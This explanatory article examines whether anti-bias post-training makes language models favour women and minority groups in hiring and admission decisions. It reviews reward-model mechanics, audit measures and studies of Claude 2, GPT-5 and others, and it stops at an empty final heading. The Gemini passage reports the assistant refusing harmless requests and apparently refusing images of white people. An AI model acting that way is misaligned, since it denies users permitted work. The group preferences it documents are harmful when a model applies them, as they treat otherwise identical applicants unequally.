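# Do Language Models Favour Disadvantaged Groups After Training Against Bias?

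## What training against bias is, and what a neutral result would look like

In training against bias, a developer tries to stop a language model from treating people worse because of their race, sex, disability or other group. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and employers and others have begun to use them for decisions about people, such as which job applicants to interview. The models learn from huge quantities of human writing, some of it prejudiced, and researchers at first worried mainly that they would repeat those prejudices. Many audits of recent models have found that they favour women and Black applicants over otherwise identical men and white applicants, while other audits have found no difference or a bias against women and Black applicants. To interpret these results, readers need a rough idea of how the training works, how researchers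 measure a preference, and what they compare it with.

### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a network on an enormous body of text to predict the next word (strictly the next token, which is a word or a piece of one) from the words before it. After each guess, the training program slightly adjusts the network's internal weights to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The result is a base model. It can continue almost any kind of text, including a cover letter or a racist tirade, because it has learned what people tend to write and has not been trained in how to behave. It is also awkward to use. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested both base models and finished assistants on hiring choices, but excluded one small base model because it needed too many retries to produce a valid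 answer.

Training against bias mostly happens during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, alongside training to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. Post-training usually starts with demonstrations, which are good answers to sample requests, written by people or other models. The developer trains the model to imitate them. A demonstration might pair a request for a joke about an ethnic minority with a polite refusal, or a question about whether women make worse engineers with an answer that rejects the premise.

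Most companies keep this training data private. Of the models Wang and colleagues studied, only Olmo 3, a family from the research institute AI2, has training data that anyone can inspect. Its demonstration set holds about 2.15 million conversations, of which about 110,000, or 5%, belong to a safety category. Using other language models as classifiers, Wang and colleagues found that 5.8% of the safety conversations mention gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability, or between 5,000 and 6,400 conversations each. Only some of these argue for the group's equal standing. The safety category draws on collections about harmful requests, attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, and when to refuse. None of this closely resembles choosing between two job applicants, so when the model compares résumés, it is largely generalising from training on other tasks.

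The stage after demonstrations uses preference judgements. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one, often following guidelines to mark down slurs and stereotypes. Nobody can rate every answer a model might give, so the developer trains a reward model, a second model that learns from these judgements to score answers. Developers usually assume that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of being preferred. If A scores one point higher, its chance is about 73%.

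In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If raters disliked sexist answers, the reward model will tend to give such answers low scores, including ones no rater saw. Other features that the raters' favourite answers shared can also raise an answer's score.

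Some developers also write down principles, such as that an answer should not discriminate, and have a model judge or revise answers against them. This replaces part of the human rating and makes the developers' intention explicit, but a rule against discrimination does not specify what the model should do with two equally good candidates.

### Residual bias, neutrality and inverted preference

A group-conditioned output is an answer that changes when someone changes only the race, gender or other group of the person described in the prompt. Some of these changes are harmless or even right, such as giving men and women different advice on cancer screening. But when a model chooses between people, or approves or rejects one person, somebody gains or loses from the change.

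After training against bias, a model's choices between people who differ only in their group can follow one of three patterns. If the model still favours the historically advantaged group, it has a residual bias. If its decisions stay the same when the group changes, it is neutral. If it favours the group seen as disadvantaged, it has an inverted preference. These terms describe only which group, if any, the model favours. Whether an inverted preference is a fault depends on a moral standard that people disagree about.

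### How researchers measure a preference

The standard test, the correspondence audit, is decades older than language models. Researchers submit job applications that match in everything relevant but differ in a signal of group, such as a name, and then count the favourable replies. Ordinary employment statistics cannot settle whether employers discriminate, because employers see things about candidates that researchers do not. In an audit, researchers assign the name at random, so nothing else about the applicants can explain a systematic difference in replies. IZA World of Labor's *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups* describes the method as the gold standard but notes that it covers only the first step of hiring.

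The test becomes cheap when a language model replaces the recruiter, and researchers can submit the same résumé twice under two names, which a human recruiter would notice. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of fourteen models 24,024 such pairs, one profile at a time, and asked whether to offer the candidate a phone interview, yes or no. Wang and colleagues showed the model two résumés together, explicitly stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status, and asked it to pick one.

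The simplest measure is the percentage-point gap, which is one group's rate of favourable replies minus the other's. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave the two names different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. The white name received the favourable answer in 953 of those and the Black name in 443. The difference of 510, divided by all 24,024 pairs, gives a gap of 2.12 points in favour of white names, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.82 to 2.43.

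A model's answers can depend on the group even when the average gap is zero. If the 1,396 split decisions in the same counts had divided evenly, the gap would have been zero, but the answer would still have changed with the name in nearly 6% of pairs. An audit also cannot prove that a gap is exactly zero. With a margin of error of about 0.3 points, a true gap of 0.2 points could easily go undetected.

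The other measure is the log discrimination ratio. *The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021) defines the discrimination ratio as the share of minority applications that get a positive reply divided by the share of majority applications that do. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and 0.75 means minority applications are a quarter less likely to get a positive reply. Taking the natural logarithm moves equal treatment to zero and makes opposite effects symmetrical, so a group scores +0.69 if its positive reply rate is twice the majority's and −0.69 if it is half.

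Wang and colleagues report a log ratio of 0.119 for women across the assistants they tested. Raising e to that power converts it to an ordinary ratio of about 1.13, so the assistants selected women about 13% more often than otherwise identical men. In a choice between one woman and one equally qualified man, the woman would be selected roughly 53% of the time and the man 47%.

Converting between the two measures requires the underlying rates. A ratio of 1.13 amounts to about six points in that two-way choice, but where employers call back 10% of men, the same ratio would mean 11.3% of women, a gap of only 1.3 points. Signs also differ between papers. Gao and colleagues subtract the Black rate from the white rate, so a positive number means an advantage for white applicants, while Wang and colleagues use a log ratio that is positive when the marginalised group has the advantage.

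### What human employers do

The best-known human baseline is Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*. In 2001 and 2002, they sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They chose distinctively white and African-American first names from Massachusetts birth records and checked with people in Chicago that the names conveyed the intended race. Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with African-American names 6.45%, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. This gap can be described as 50% more callbacks for white names or 33% fewer for African-American names, depending on which rate is the denominator, and the two descriptions are easy to mistake for different findings.

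Eighteen years later, Kline, Rose and Walters reported a much larger experiment in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent over 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 points, or 9%. The gap in points is fairly close to the 2004 result, but the ratio is far smaller, mainly because employers replied much more often overall. Gao and colleagues compared their models with a lower figure from this experiment, 1.6 points, which they describe as the gap within employers. Compared with the overall 2.1-point gap, GPT-3.5-turbo is almost exactly level with the human recruiters.

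Kline and colleagues found no average difference between men and women, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gender gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most against Black applicants accounted for nearly half of the contacts those applicants lost.

Researchers use the meta-analysis by Lippens and colleagues as a baseline that does not depend on one country or one set of firms. It pools 306 experiments from 169 studies that appeared between 2005 and 2020, covering more than 900,000 applications. Wang and colleagues take their human benchmarks from its published version: ratios of 1.04 for women against men, 0.68 for Black against white applicants, and 0.59 for disabled against non-disabled applicants.

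| Source | Comparison | Gap in points | Ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | Black vs white names | 3.20 against Black names | 0.67 | −0.40 |
| Kline and colleagues | Black vs white names | 2.1 against Black names | 0.92 | −0.09 |
| Lippens and colleagues, published version | Women vs men | (pooled ratio only) | 1.04 | +0.04 |
| Same | Black vs white applicants | (pooled ratio only) | 0.68 | −0.38 |
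| Same | Disabled vs non-disabled applicants | (pooled ratio only) | 0.59 | −0.53 |

These figures are less certain than their two decimal places imply. The 2021 working paper gave 0.64 for Black applicants and 0.56 for disabled applicants, and the experiments behind each average differ considerably. The disability figure has the least evidence behind it. *Different Market, Same Treatment?* (Devos, Lippens and colleagues, 2026), which combined audits of hiring and housing, had 1,670 measured effects for race and ethnicity and 187 for health and disability. IZA World of Labor also says that some of the fictitious disabled applicants may have been less suited to the job if the advertisement left out a relevant requirement, so part of that gap may not be discrimination.

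A model that favours women may not have overshot, because human employers already favour them very slightly in these experiments, though men tend to do better in male-dominated occupations. A model that chose women 4% more often would match human employers but still not be neutral. Employers show a much clearer bias against racial minorities and disabled people, so a model can be far less biased than employers and still be biased against these groups.

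The sizes of the two results are also only roughly comparable, although their directions can be compared on a shared scale. A human recruiter can call back both applicants or neither, whereas a model that must pick one of two résumés has to choose on some basis even when the two are equally strong.

### Three standards for judging a preference

Equal treatment is the rule that changing only a person's group must not change the decision. Gao and colleagues adopt this rule when they write that a screener favouring either side fails a basic requirement. An audit with paired résumés measures how far decisions depart from it.

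On the compensatory view, a decision-maker may favour a group to make up for past or continuing wrongs against it. A gap in the group's favour may therefore be acceptable, or even owed, depending on the group's history and present treatment.

On the prioritarian view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Group membership then counts only as evidence of how well off a person is, and better information about that person can override it.

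Suppose two equally qualified people apply for one job, a Black applicant from a wealthy family and a white applicant who grew up in poverty and is still poor. Someone who holds the compensatory view about racial discrimination has a reason to favour the Black applicant, while a prioritarian has a reason to favour the white one. Equal treatment by race requires only that the employer would have chosen the same person if the applicants' races had been swapped.

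## How training against bias can overshoot

Training against bias aims to make a model neutral, but it could go too far and make the model favour the groups it was previously biased against. Researchers have suggested several ways this could happen. They have observed some of them in experiments, but others are still guesses, partly because companies keep their training data private.

### When raters see only one kind of mistake

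Suppose a developer is building a reward model for hiring advice. An answer scores −1 if it disfavours a minority candidate, 0 if it is neutral and +1 if it favours that candidate. The developer is worried about prejudice against minority candidates, so raters only compare neutral answers with disfavouring ones. They choose the neutral answer in 90% of cases.

The simplest reward is a weight w multiplied by the score. A neutral answer then gets 0 and a disfavouring one gets −w, so the standard formula gives a 1 / (1 + e^−w) chance that the neutral answer is preferred. Setting that to 0.9 gives w = ln 9, or about 2.2. An answer that favours the minority candidate gets +w, which is as far above the neutral answer as the neutral answer is above the disfavouring one. The reward model therefore predicts that raters would prefer the favouring answer to the neutral one 90% of the time. No rater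 expressed that preference. The prediction comes from fitting a linear reward to disfavouring and neutral answers, then extending it to favouring ones.

RLHF would then train the model towards this mistake. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual objective, which is the expected reward minus a constant β times the model's divergence from its starting point. The model that maximises this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, a model might start with 10% disfavouring answers, 80% neutral and 10% favouring, so that it has no average gap. With β = 1, the multipliers are 1/9, 1 and 9, and the trained model favours the minority candidate in 53% of its answers. Halving β, which weakens the pull towards the starting point, raises that to 91%.

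The developer can remove this effect by adding mirrored comparisons, in which raters choose between a neutral answer and one that favours the candidate. Suppose raters again choose the neutral answer 90% of the time. If the two kinds of comparison are equally common, the higher-scoring answer wins half of all comparisons, and the best-fitting weight is zero. If only a tenth of the comparisons are mirrored, the linear reward still predicts that raters will prefer the favouring answer to the neutral one 82% of the time.

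Setting the weight to zero also removes the penalty for disfavouring the candidate, because a linear reward cannot peak at neutrality. A reward that deducts ln 9 for any departure from neutrality, in either direction, matches both sets of judgements exactly.

Real reward models are large neural networks and need not extrapolate in a straight line. One could instead learn a separate value for each of the three kinds of answer. The original one-sided comparisons would then fix the gap between neutral and disfavouring answers but would not determine the value of a favouring answer. If training also pulls all values slightly towards zero, a common precaution, the neutral answer ends up at about 1.1, the disfavouring one at −1.1 and the favouring one at 0. These values give the neutral answer a 75% chance of being preferred to the favouring one. The same judgements may or may not produce an overshoot,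 depending on how the network generalises.

This route is only a proposed explanation for how any actual assistant behaves, but researchers have the tools to test it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the experimenters flip hiring preferences towards the gender stereotype with a chosen probability, train reward models on the altered pairs, and use those models to pick the answers for fine-tuning a language model. A similar experiment that deleted the mirrored comparisons instead of flipping preferences would test the example directly.

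### Debiasing past the neutral point

Researchers have also measured models going past neutral after debiasing with methods other than RLHF. Many of these researchers use StereoSet, a set of sentences with stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions. A model's stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which it assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version, so 50 is neutral.

In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a model to forget stereotyped sentences and retain anti-stereotyped ones. Both steps lower the model's stereotype score, and neither stops at 50, the score that indicates no preference, so the model can come to prefer anti-stereotyped sentences. To prevent this, the researchers check the score during training and swap the two sets of sentences for any type of bias that has dropped below 50. Mixing a few anti-stereotyped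 sentences into the set to be forgotten also slows the reversal.

Some of the older methods they tested lacked this safeguard. Training Mistral 7B, a small open model, on anti-stereotyped sentences took its score from 65.2 to 47.6. BiasEdit, which alters a small part of a model's weights, took Meta's Llama 3 8B from 67.7 to 45.2, and to 40.3 on stereotypes about professions. BiasEdit aims for equal probabilities, so a one-sided goal cannot explain that result. It also cut Llama's score for sensible language by 26 points, so some of the apparent reversal may be damage to the model.

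Training on balanced data can overshoot in some cases and not others. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) reports on three small models fine-tuned on gender-balanced text. The models came close to neutral on sentences with a male stereotype but overcorrected on sentences with a female one.

These experiments show that debiasing can move a model past the neutral point. However, they only measure which sentence a model assigns a higher probability, and a model that scores 45 on StereoSet will not necessarily favour a minority applicant.

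### Ganguli and colleagues: RLHF and an instruction to be fair

In an early experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, a model's decisions about people went from bias in one direction to bias in the other during RLHF. For *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) wrote a prompt in which a law professor asks whether to admit a student to an oversubscribed class. The prompt gave the student's race, sex, admission test score and undergraduate grades, taken from a survey of 27,000 American law students in the 1990s. The researchers changed only the student's race, between Black and white, and measured how much the model's probability of answering yes changed.

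The researchers asked the question in three ways. The plain version asked only for a decision, and the second added a request that the recommendation be fair and in no way based on race or gender. The third included that request and also had the model write out how to answer fairly before deciding. After 800 steps (rounds of adjustment) of RLHF, the largest model, with 175 billion adjustable weights, was about 3 points less likely to admit a Black student when given the plain version, but about 7 points more likely when given the third.

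The amount of RLHF mattered as much as the wording. The researchers tested the same model after 50 and 100 steps of RLHF, then every 100 steps up to 1,000.

| Prompt | Gap at 50 steps | Reaches equal treatment | Gap at 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | About 15 points against Black students | Never | Smaller, still against Black students |
| With request to be fair | About 15 points against | At about 600 steps | About 10 points in favour |
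| With request and reasoning | About 5 points against | At about 200 steps | In favour |

In this model, RLHF alone reduced a residual bias without reversing it. The preference reversed only when RLHF was combined with an explicit request for fairness. This is odd because the request ruled out any use of race, so a model that followed it exactly would have shown no preference. Ganguli and colleagues never defined bias for the model and relied on what it had already learned about the concept. Human writing about avoiding discrimination includes arguments for giving disadvantaged groups extra help, so the model may have learned that avoiding discrimination can mean either ignoring race or giving such help, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

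The gap also depended on model size, staying near zero below 52 billion parameters with both the plain question and the simple request. Ganguli and colleagues took no position on whether the overshoot was a fault, and noted that some institutions might want it as a way to correct for past injustice where the law allows.

The evidence is direct, but it comes from one company's models and a single prompt, which covers one kind of decision and two races. The researchers did not systematically vary the prompt's wording. The evidence also starts partway through post-training, whereas Wang and colleagues' later comparison of base models with finished assistants covers all of it.

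### Tamkin and colleagues: an inverted preference in Claude 2

The same company soon found an inverted preference in an assistant already on the market, this time without asking it to be fair. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) had a language model propose 96 topics for decisions about people. They kept the 70 suitable ones, which ranged from mortgages, parole and organ transplants to returning a purchase and going on a date. In every scenario, a yes was good for the person. Human raters gave the questions an average of 4.76 out of 5 for quality.

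The researchers filled each scenario with every combination of nine ages, three genders (male, female and non-binary) and five racial groups, which made 9,450 questions. In a second version, they replaced the stated race and gender with a name that suggested them. They recorded the probability that Claude 2 would answer yes.

The researchers summarised the results using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no. This keeps differences visible when nearly everyone gets a yes. They used a regression to estimate how far each age, gender and race moved the log-odds from those of a white man aged 60, and called this shift the discrimination score. A score of zero means equal treatment, and a score of +1 would raise someone's chance of a yes from 50% to 73%.

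Claude 2 favoured women over men, non-binary people over men, and every non-white group over white people. It was less favourable to people over 60 than to younger people. The preference for Black over white people appeared in nearly all the scenarios, so the average was not the result of a few odd questions. When the prompts used names instead of stating race and gender, the racial preferences became much smaller, and the one for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

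Rewriting the questions changed the size of the preferences more than their direction. Emotional language made them larger, and writing the questions as a formal bulleted list made them smaller. Reminding the model that discrimination is illegal removed most of these preferences, so it was able to give more equal answers.

The test used paragraph-long descriptions of invented people and did not vary income, health or religion. It also measured each characteristic separately, so it could not show whether, say, Black women fared differently from what the combined race and gender scores would predict.

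Tamkin and colleagues offered two possible explanations, and called both speculation. The people who rated answers during RLHF may have had different preferences from the median American voter. Or the model may have overgeneralised from prompts that Anthropic had collected to counter racism and sexism, and so favoured the groups in those prompts more generally. Although the researchers worked at Anthropic, which trained the model, they could not say which explanation was right, because separating the two would mean training large models many times.

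### Do raters' preferences reach the model?

The first suggestion is that raters differ in what they consider fair, and that a reward model learns their views and passes them on. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) tested whether raters differ by showing 1,000 online workers pairs of often toxic comments that were alike except for the group mentioned. They asked whether a moderator could fairly delete one comment and keep the other. People whose education ended with high school had 21% lower odds of accepting unequal treatment than people with at least a bachelor's degree. Independents had 19% lower odds than Democrats, while Republicans did not clearly differ from Democrats. Models trained on different groups' answers also behaved differently.

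Who does the rating therefore matters, though the political pattern is not a simple left-right split. The two-way comparison counted all departures from equal treatment together, whichever group they protected, so we cannot infer from it whether better-educated raters would push a hiring model towards minority candidates.

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested the next stage of training by building reward models from public preference data. They gave each model two copies of the same answer with different openings, such as "I am a woman" and "I am a man". A model unaffected by the speaker's gender would pick each copy half the time. One trained on upvotes from a legal advice forum on Reddit picked "I am a woman" over "I am a man" 90% of the time and "I am black" over "I am white" 79% of the time. When the researchers added "I am a woman"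 to the worse of two different answers, the model's accuracy fell by as much as 18 points.

Kumar and colleagues traced the preference to the data. Before training on Reddit upvotes, the underlying language models had quite different preferences when asked to choose, and some preferred white speakers. After the training, they all tended to favour women and Black speakers. Reddit users were voting for useful comments and had no guidelines about bias, so a reward model can develop this preference without any training against bias.

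Reward models trained on another dataset, Anthropic's public preference data, gave different results. They scored answers highest when there was no personal opening, scored women only slightly higher than men, and tended to score white speakers higher than Black speakers, though the racial results were noisy. This makes it less likely that Claude 2 picked up raters' preferences directly, unless Anthropic used very different data for that model.

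This test also differs from a hiring decision because the openings describe the person giving the answer, whereas an audit changes the person being judged. The researchers did not train an assistant with these reward models, either.

Their remedy resembles the mirrored comparisons in the worked example. They made three copies of each training comparison, attached randomly chosen openings to the answers, and kept the raters' original choices. The reward model could then learn that the opening was unrelated to the answer's quality. Its preferences between the group labels fell close to zero, with little loss of accuracy.

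Reward models can also be biased against disadvantaged groups. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (also called African American English). They translated standard test questions and answers into the dialect with a program that follows hand-written rules. The models agreed with human preferences about 4 percentage points less often on the translated text, and all 17 gave it lower scores than the original. The models also scored mainstream English replies higher than dialect replies, even when the user had written in the dialect.

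Results were more mixed for human-written text. With social media posts and transcribed speech, six of the models preferred mainstream English, nine preferred the dialect and two showed no clear preference. Stilted translation may therefore explain some of the original penalty. Linguistics students who speak the dialect had rated the output of part of the translation method only moderately natural. But the posts came without a user's question, which is an unusual input for a reward model, so neither test is conclusive.

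A developer could end up with a system that favours people described as Black but gives lower scores to the way some Black people write. Reward models also pick up other unintended patterns. Song and colleagues found that eight reward models gave different average scores to expert-written abstracts from different academic fields. These experiments establish that reward models can learn preferences for or against a group from their data, but nobody has traced Claude 2's preferences back to its raters.

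### Do lessons about one group spread to others?

Overgeneralisation, the other suggested cause, would make an inverted preference strongest for the groups that the anti-bias prompts covered most. Claude 2's treatment of age fits this. It did not favour older people, as it should have if it had learned to favour anyone who might face discrimination. Prompts against racism and sexism would have taught it little about age. Ganguli and colleagues found a similar pattern on a test of stereotypes, where their models showed less bias on race, gender and sexual orientation than on age, disability or appearance. They guessed that people had challenged the models more often on the first three topics while the company was collecting training data.

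Newer models show race and gender biases in the same direction. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. All 22 gender biases it detected favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. Unusual raters at one company could hardly be the only cause. Similar anti-bias prompts at several companies could explain the pattern, but so could similar rating guidelines or shared public data.

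Experiments confirm that training a model on questions about one group changes its answers about others. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) used direct preference optimisation to train three small assistants on questions about gender from the Bias Benchmark for QA. This method trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Half of the benchmark's questions leave out the information needed to answer. For example, if a model is told only that parents are choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher, and is asked which teacher is bad, it should reply that it cannot tell.

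Overall accuracy rose for every other characteristic tested, including race, age and disability, so most of the spillover was helpful. But on questions with missing information, all three models became less accurate about physical appearance, and one also became less accurate about sexual orientation and disability. The accuracy figures do not show whether the new mistakes followed stereotypes or went against them. Because the models were trained and tested on the same benchmark, it is also hard to tell whether they became fairer or became better at answering questions in that format.

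For *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) ran 160 experiments on ten models. In each experiment, they tried to reduce one kind of bias (gender, race, religion or profession) and then tested all four with a score that rewards both neutrality and sensible language. The score clearly improved for the targeted kind of bias in 20.6% of cases, but clearly worsened in 31.5% of the checks on the other kinds.

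These studies tried to reduce bias by adding instructions, editing weights and removing a supposed bias direction from the model's internal activity. None of these methods is RLHF, and a lower combined score can mean that the model became less coherent, not more biased. The religion test had only 78 examples. Spillover between groups occurs in small models, but these studies do not show that it reverses a model's preference between groups when the model makes decisions about people.

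### Google's image generator

The best-documented case of a correction spreading too far in a finished product involves image generation. Google added this feature to Gemini, its AI assistant, in February 2024 and within three weeks had stopped it from generating images of people. Users had received pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gemini had apparently refused to generate images of white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024).

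Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators and to work for users around the world. Someone who asks for football players, for instance, probably wants players of more than one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as requests for a specific type of person or a historical setting. Separately, the model became more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

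By Google's own account, this was an overshoot. Google wanted the system to vary ethnicity when a request left it open, but the system also did so when the request or historical fact already determined it. Raghavan did not describe the tuning method, so it is unclear whether a reward model was involved, and generating a varied crowd is a different task from choosing between two applicants. The error was also unusually easy to see, because a single picture of a Black Nazi soldier looks wrong. A preference for women in hiring is harder to detect, because each decision to interview a woman looks reasonable on its own and the pattern appears only when someone compares many decisions.

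## Comparing models before and after post-training

Researchers can measure the overall effect of post-training by giving the same test to a base model and to the assistant built from it. Wang and colleagues did this for hiring and concluded that post-training makes the preferences for women and Black candidates about five times as strong. Much of that increase may arise only because assistants choose less randomly than base models. But the data also contain evidence that post-training adds a preference for women in jobs where the base models had none.

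### The hiring experiment

Wang and colleagues used a US government database of the skills, education and experience each occupation requires. They kept 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of American employment, and generated 100 fictitious candidates for each, with qualifications drawn at random from a range typical of the job. Every résumé came in eight versions, one for each combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or non-disabled, and a short block near the top stated all three. They then picked 400 pairs of different candidates per occupation, which made 70,800 choices for each model. The model read the job requirements and the two résumés, in random order, and answered 1 or 2 to choose between them.

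The researchers tested nine base models and 20 assistants, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Ten of the assistants can be paired with the base model they were trained from, and two of those ten share a base model.

The candidates in a pair differ in qualifications as well as group, so the researchers used a logistic regression to separate the two:

log(P(A) / P(B)) = β₁ × (female A − female B) + β₂ × (Black A − Black B) + β₃ × (disabled A − disabled B) + qualifications + order

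P(A) is the probability that the model picks candidate A, and "female A" is 1 if A is a woman and 0 if A is a man. The last two terms account for differences in education, experience, grades and skills, and for which résumé came first. If two candidates differ only in gender, β₁ is the log discrimination ratio for women.

Across the 20 assistants, the coefficient was +0.119 for women, +0.079 for Black candidates and −0.066 for disabled candidates. Against an otherwise identical rival, a Black candidate would win about 52% of the time and a disabled candidate 48%. Every assistant favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. Some favoured disabled candidates and others penalised them, and the average penalty was much smaller than the one human employers impose. The effects are roughly additive, so a Black woman gets both advantages.

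The base models leaned in the same directions but more weakly, with coefficients of +0.026 for women, +0.019 for Black candidates and −0.035 for disabled candidates. Within the matched pairs, post-training increased the coefficient for women by 396%, the coefficient for Black candidates by 413% and the disability penalty by 152%.

### Stronger preferences or less random choices?

The base models chose almost at random. An extra year of education raised a candidate's chance of being chosen from 50% to only 50.5%, compared with 53% in the assistants. This is unsurprising because base models have had little practice at answering questions. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that three base models picked the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set, and it leaves those answers out of its analysis of preferences. The pooled hiring data show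 no overall preference for the first or second résumé, but opposite preferences in different models could have cancelled out.

A logistic regression can only estimate how much each attribute affects a model's choices relative to the randomness in those choices. Suppose a model gives each candidate points for education, gender and so on, adds a random number to each total, and picks the candidate with the higher result. If post-training only shrinks the random part to a quarter of its size, every coefficient quadruples, even though each attribute is still worth the same number of points.

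Something close to this happened in the matched pairs:

| Coefficient | Base models | Their assistants | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | +0.026 | +0.126 | 5.0 times |
| Black candidate | +0.019 | +0.096 | 5.1 times |
| Disabled candidate | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 times |
| One more year of education | +0.021 | +0.097 | 4.5 times |
| One more year of experience | +0.094 | +0.399 | 4.3 times |
| General skills, one standard deviation | +0.074 | +0.304 | 4.1 times |
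| Grades, one standard deviation | +0.142 | +0.496 | 3.5 times |
| Technology skills | +0.088 | +0.295 | 3.4 times |

The weight on every qualification rose by 235% to 352%. If the coefficient for women had grown only at the same rate as these weights, its increase would still have been about 60% to 90% as large.

Another way to remove the effect of randomness is to divide each group's coefficient by the coefficient for a year of education. Across all 29 models, the advantage for women was equivalent to about 1.2 years of education in the base models and 1.0 in the assistants. The advantage for Black candidates fell from 0.9 years to 0.6, and the disability penalty fell from 1.6 years to 0.5. The matched pairs give slightly different results because they leave out ten assistants, such as GPT-5, that had no base model in the set. In these pairs, the advantage rose from 1.2 years to 1.3 for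 women and from 0.9 to 1.0 for Black candidates, while the disability penalty fell from 1.6 years to 0.9.

These conversions are rough because each base-model figure is one small, noisy number divided by another. Given the published standard errors, the 1.2 years for women could be anything from about 0.7 to 1.7. The data therefore do not establish that gender or race matters more, relative to qualifications, after post-training. For disability, the paper's conclusion that post-training worsens the penalty depends on how the penalty is measured. After post-training, a disabled candidate loses more often to an otherwise identical rival but needs less extra education to make up the difference.

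An employer may reasonably care more about the absolute size of the bias. A model that picks at random is useless for hiring but treats groups almost equally. An assistant that picks women 53% of the time will pick noticeably more women than men over thousands of decisions.

A breakdown by occupation suggests that post-training did more than reduce randomness. It seems to have added a general preference for women on top of a weak occupational stereotype. In the matched base models, the regression puts the advantage for women at about zero in the most male-dominated occupations and +0.05 in the most female-dominated ones, which looks like an ordinary stereotype. If post-training had only multiplied everything by four or five, the first figure would have stayed near zero and the second would have risen to more than 0.2. Instead they became about +0.11 and +0.15. Measured in years of education,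 the advantage rose from zero to about 1.1 in the most male-dominated occupations and fell from about 2.4 to 1.5 in the most female-dominated ones. The base figures are noisy, but simple multiplication fits badly at both ends. There is no equally clear test for race, because the base models' preference for Black candidates did not vary reliably with the share of Black workers in an occupation.

The assistants' preference also depends on the candidate's record. A one-standard-deviation increase in general skills adds 0.19 to the log odds for a white, non-disabled man and 0.32 for a white, non-disabled woman. Black and disabled candidates also get more credit for skills. When a résumé shows no work experience, the advantage for women shrinks from about 0.14 to 0.10, and the disability penalty grows from about 0.07 to 0.12. Economists have described similar behaviour in human employers, who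 may see a good record as a sign of greater ability in someone from a disadvantaged group but expect less of that person when the record is missing. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the models' implied beliefs about these groups are accurate.

Comparing the matched pairs cannot isolate the effect of training against bias, because post-training also teaches models to follow instructions, answer in the requested format and refuse harmful requests.

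### A second comparison, with names instead of labels

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of ten models from ten developers and found much smaller changes. Each model chose between two candidates for the same job. The researchers kept one candidate the same and varied the other's name to signal race and gender, and graduation year to signal age. They ran each comparison 20 times, ten with the candidates in each order, and forced the model to answer in a valid format, which reduces the noise that makes base models hard to interpret.

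After post-training, the models were on average about 1.5 percentage points more likely to choose a Black applicant and 1.1 points more likely to choose a woman. A few models account for most of these changes. Google's Gemma 3 went from 7.1 points against Black applicants to 0.2 against, and IBM's Granite 4 went from 6.5 points against to 1.0 in favour. In both cases, post-training removed an existing bias and left the model close to neutral. Without these two models, the average change for race is about zero. By contrast, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3 moved further from neutral, from 3.3 points in favour of women to 9.8. Without it, the average change for women is 0.5 points, which is still statistically significant.

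The most consistent change went against older applicants, whose chances fell by 3.6 points on average and in eight of the ten models.

These results fit the idea that post-training mainly makes models choose less randomly. Qualifications explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% in the assistants', while the share explained by race, gender and age together rose only from 1.5% to 1.6%. The names may also explain part of the difference from the first experiment, because Claude 2's racial preferences shrank similarly when Tamkin and colleagues replaced stated race with names.

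### Tracing the preference to the training data

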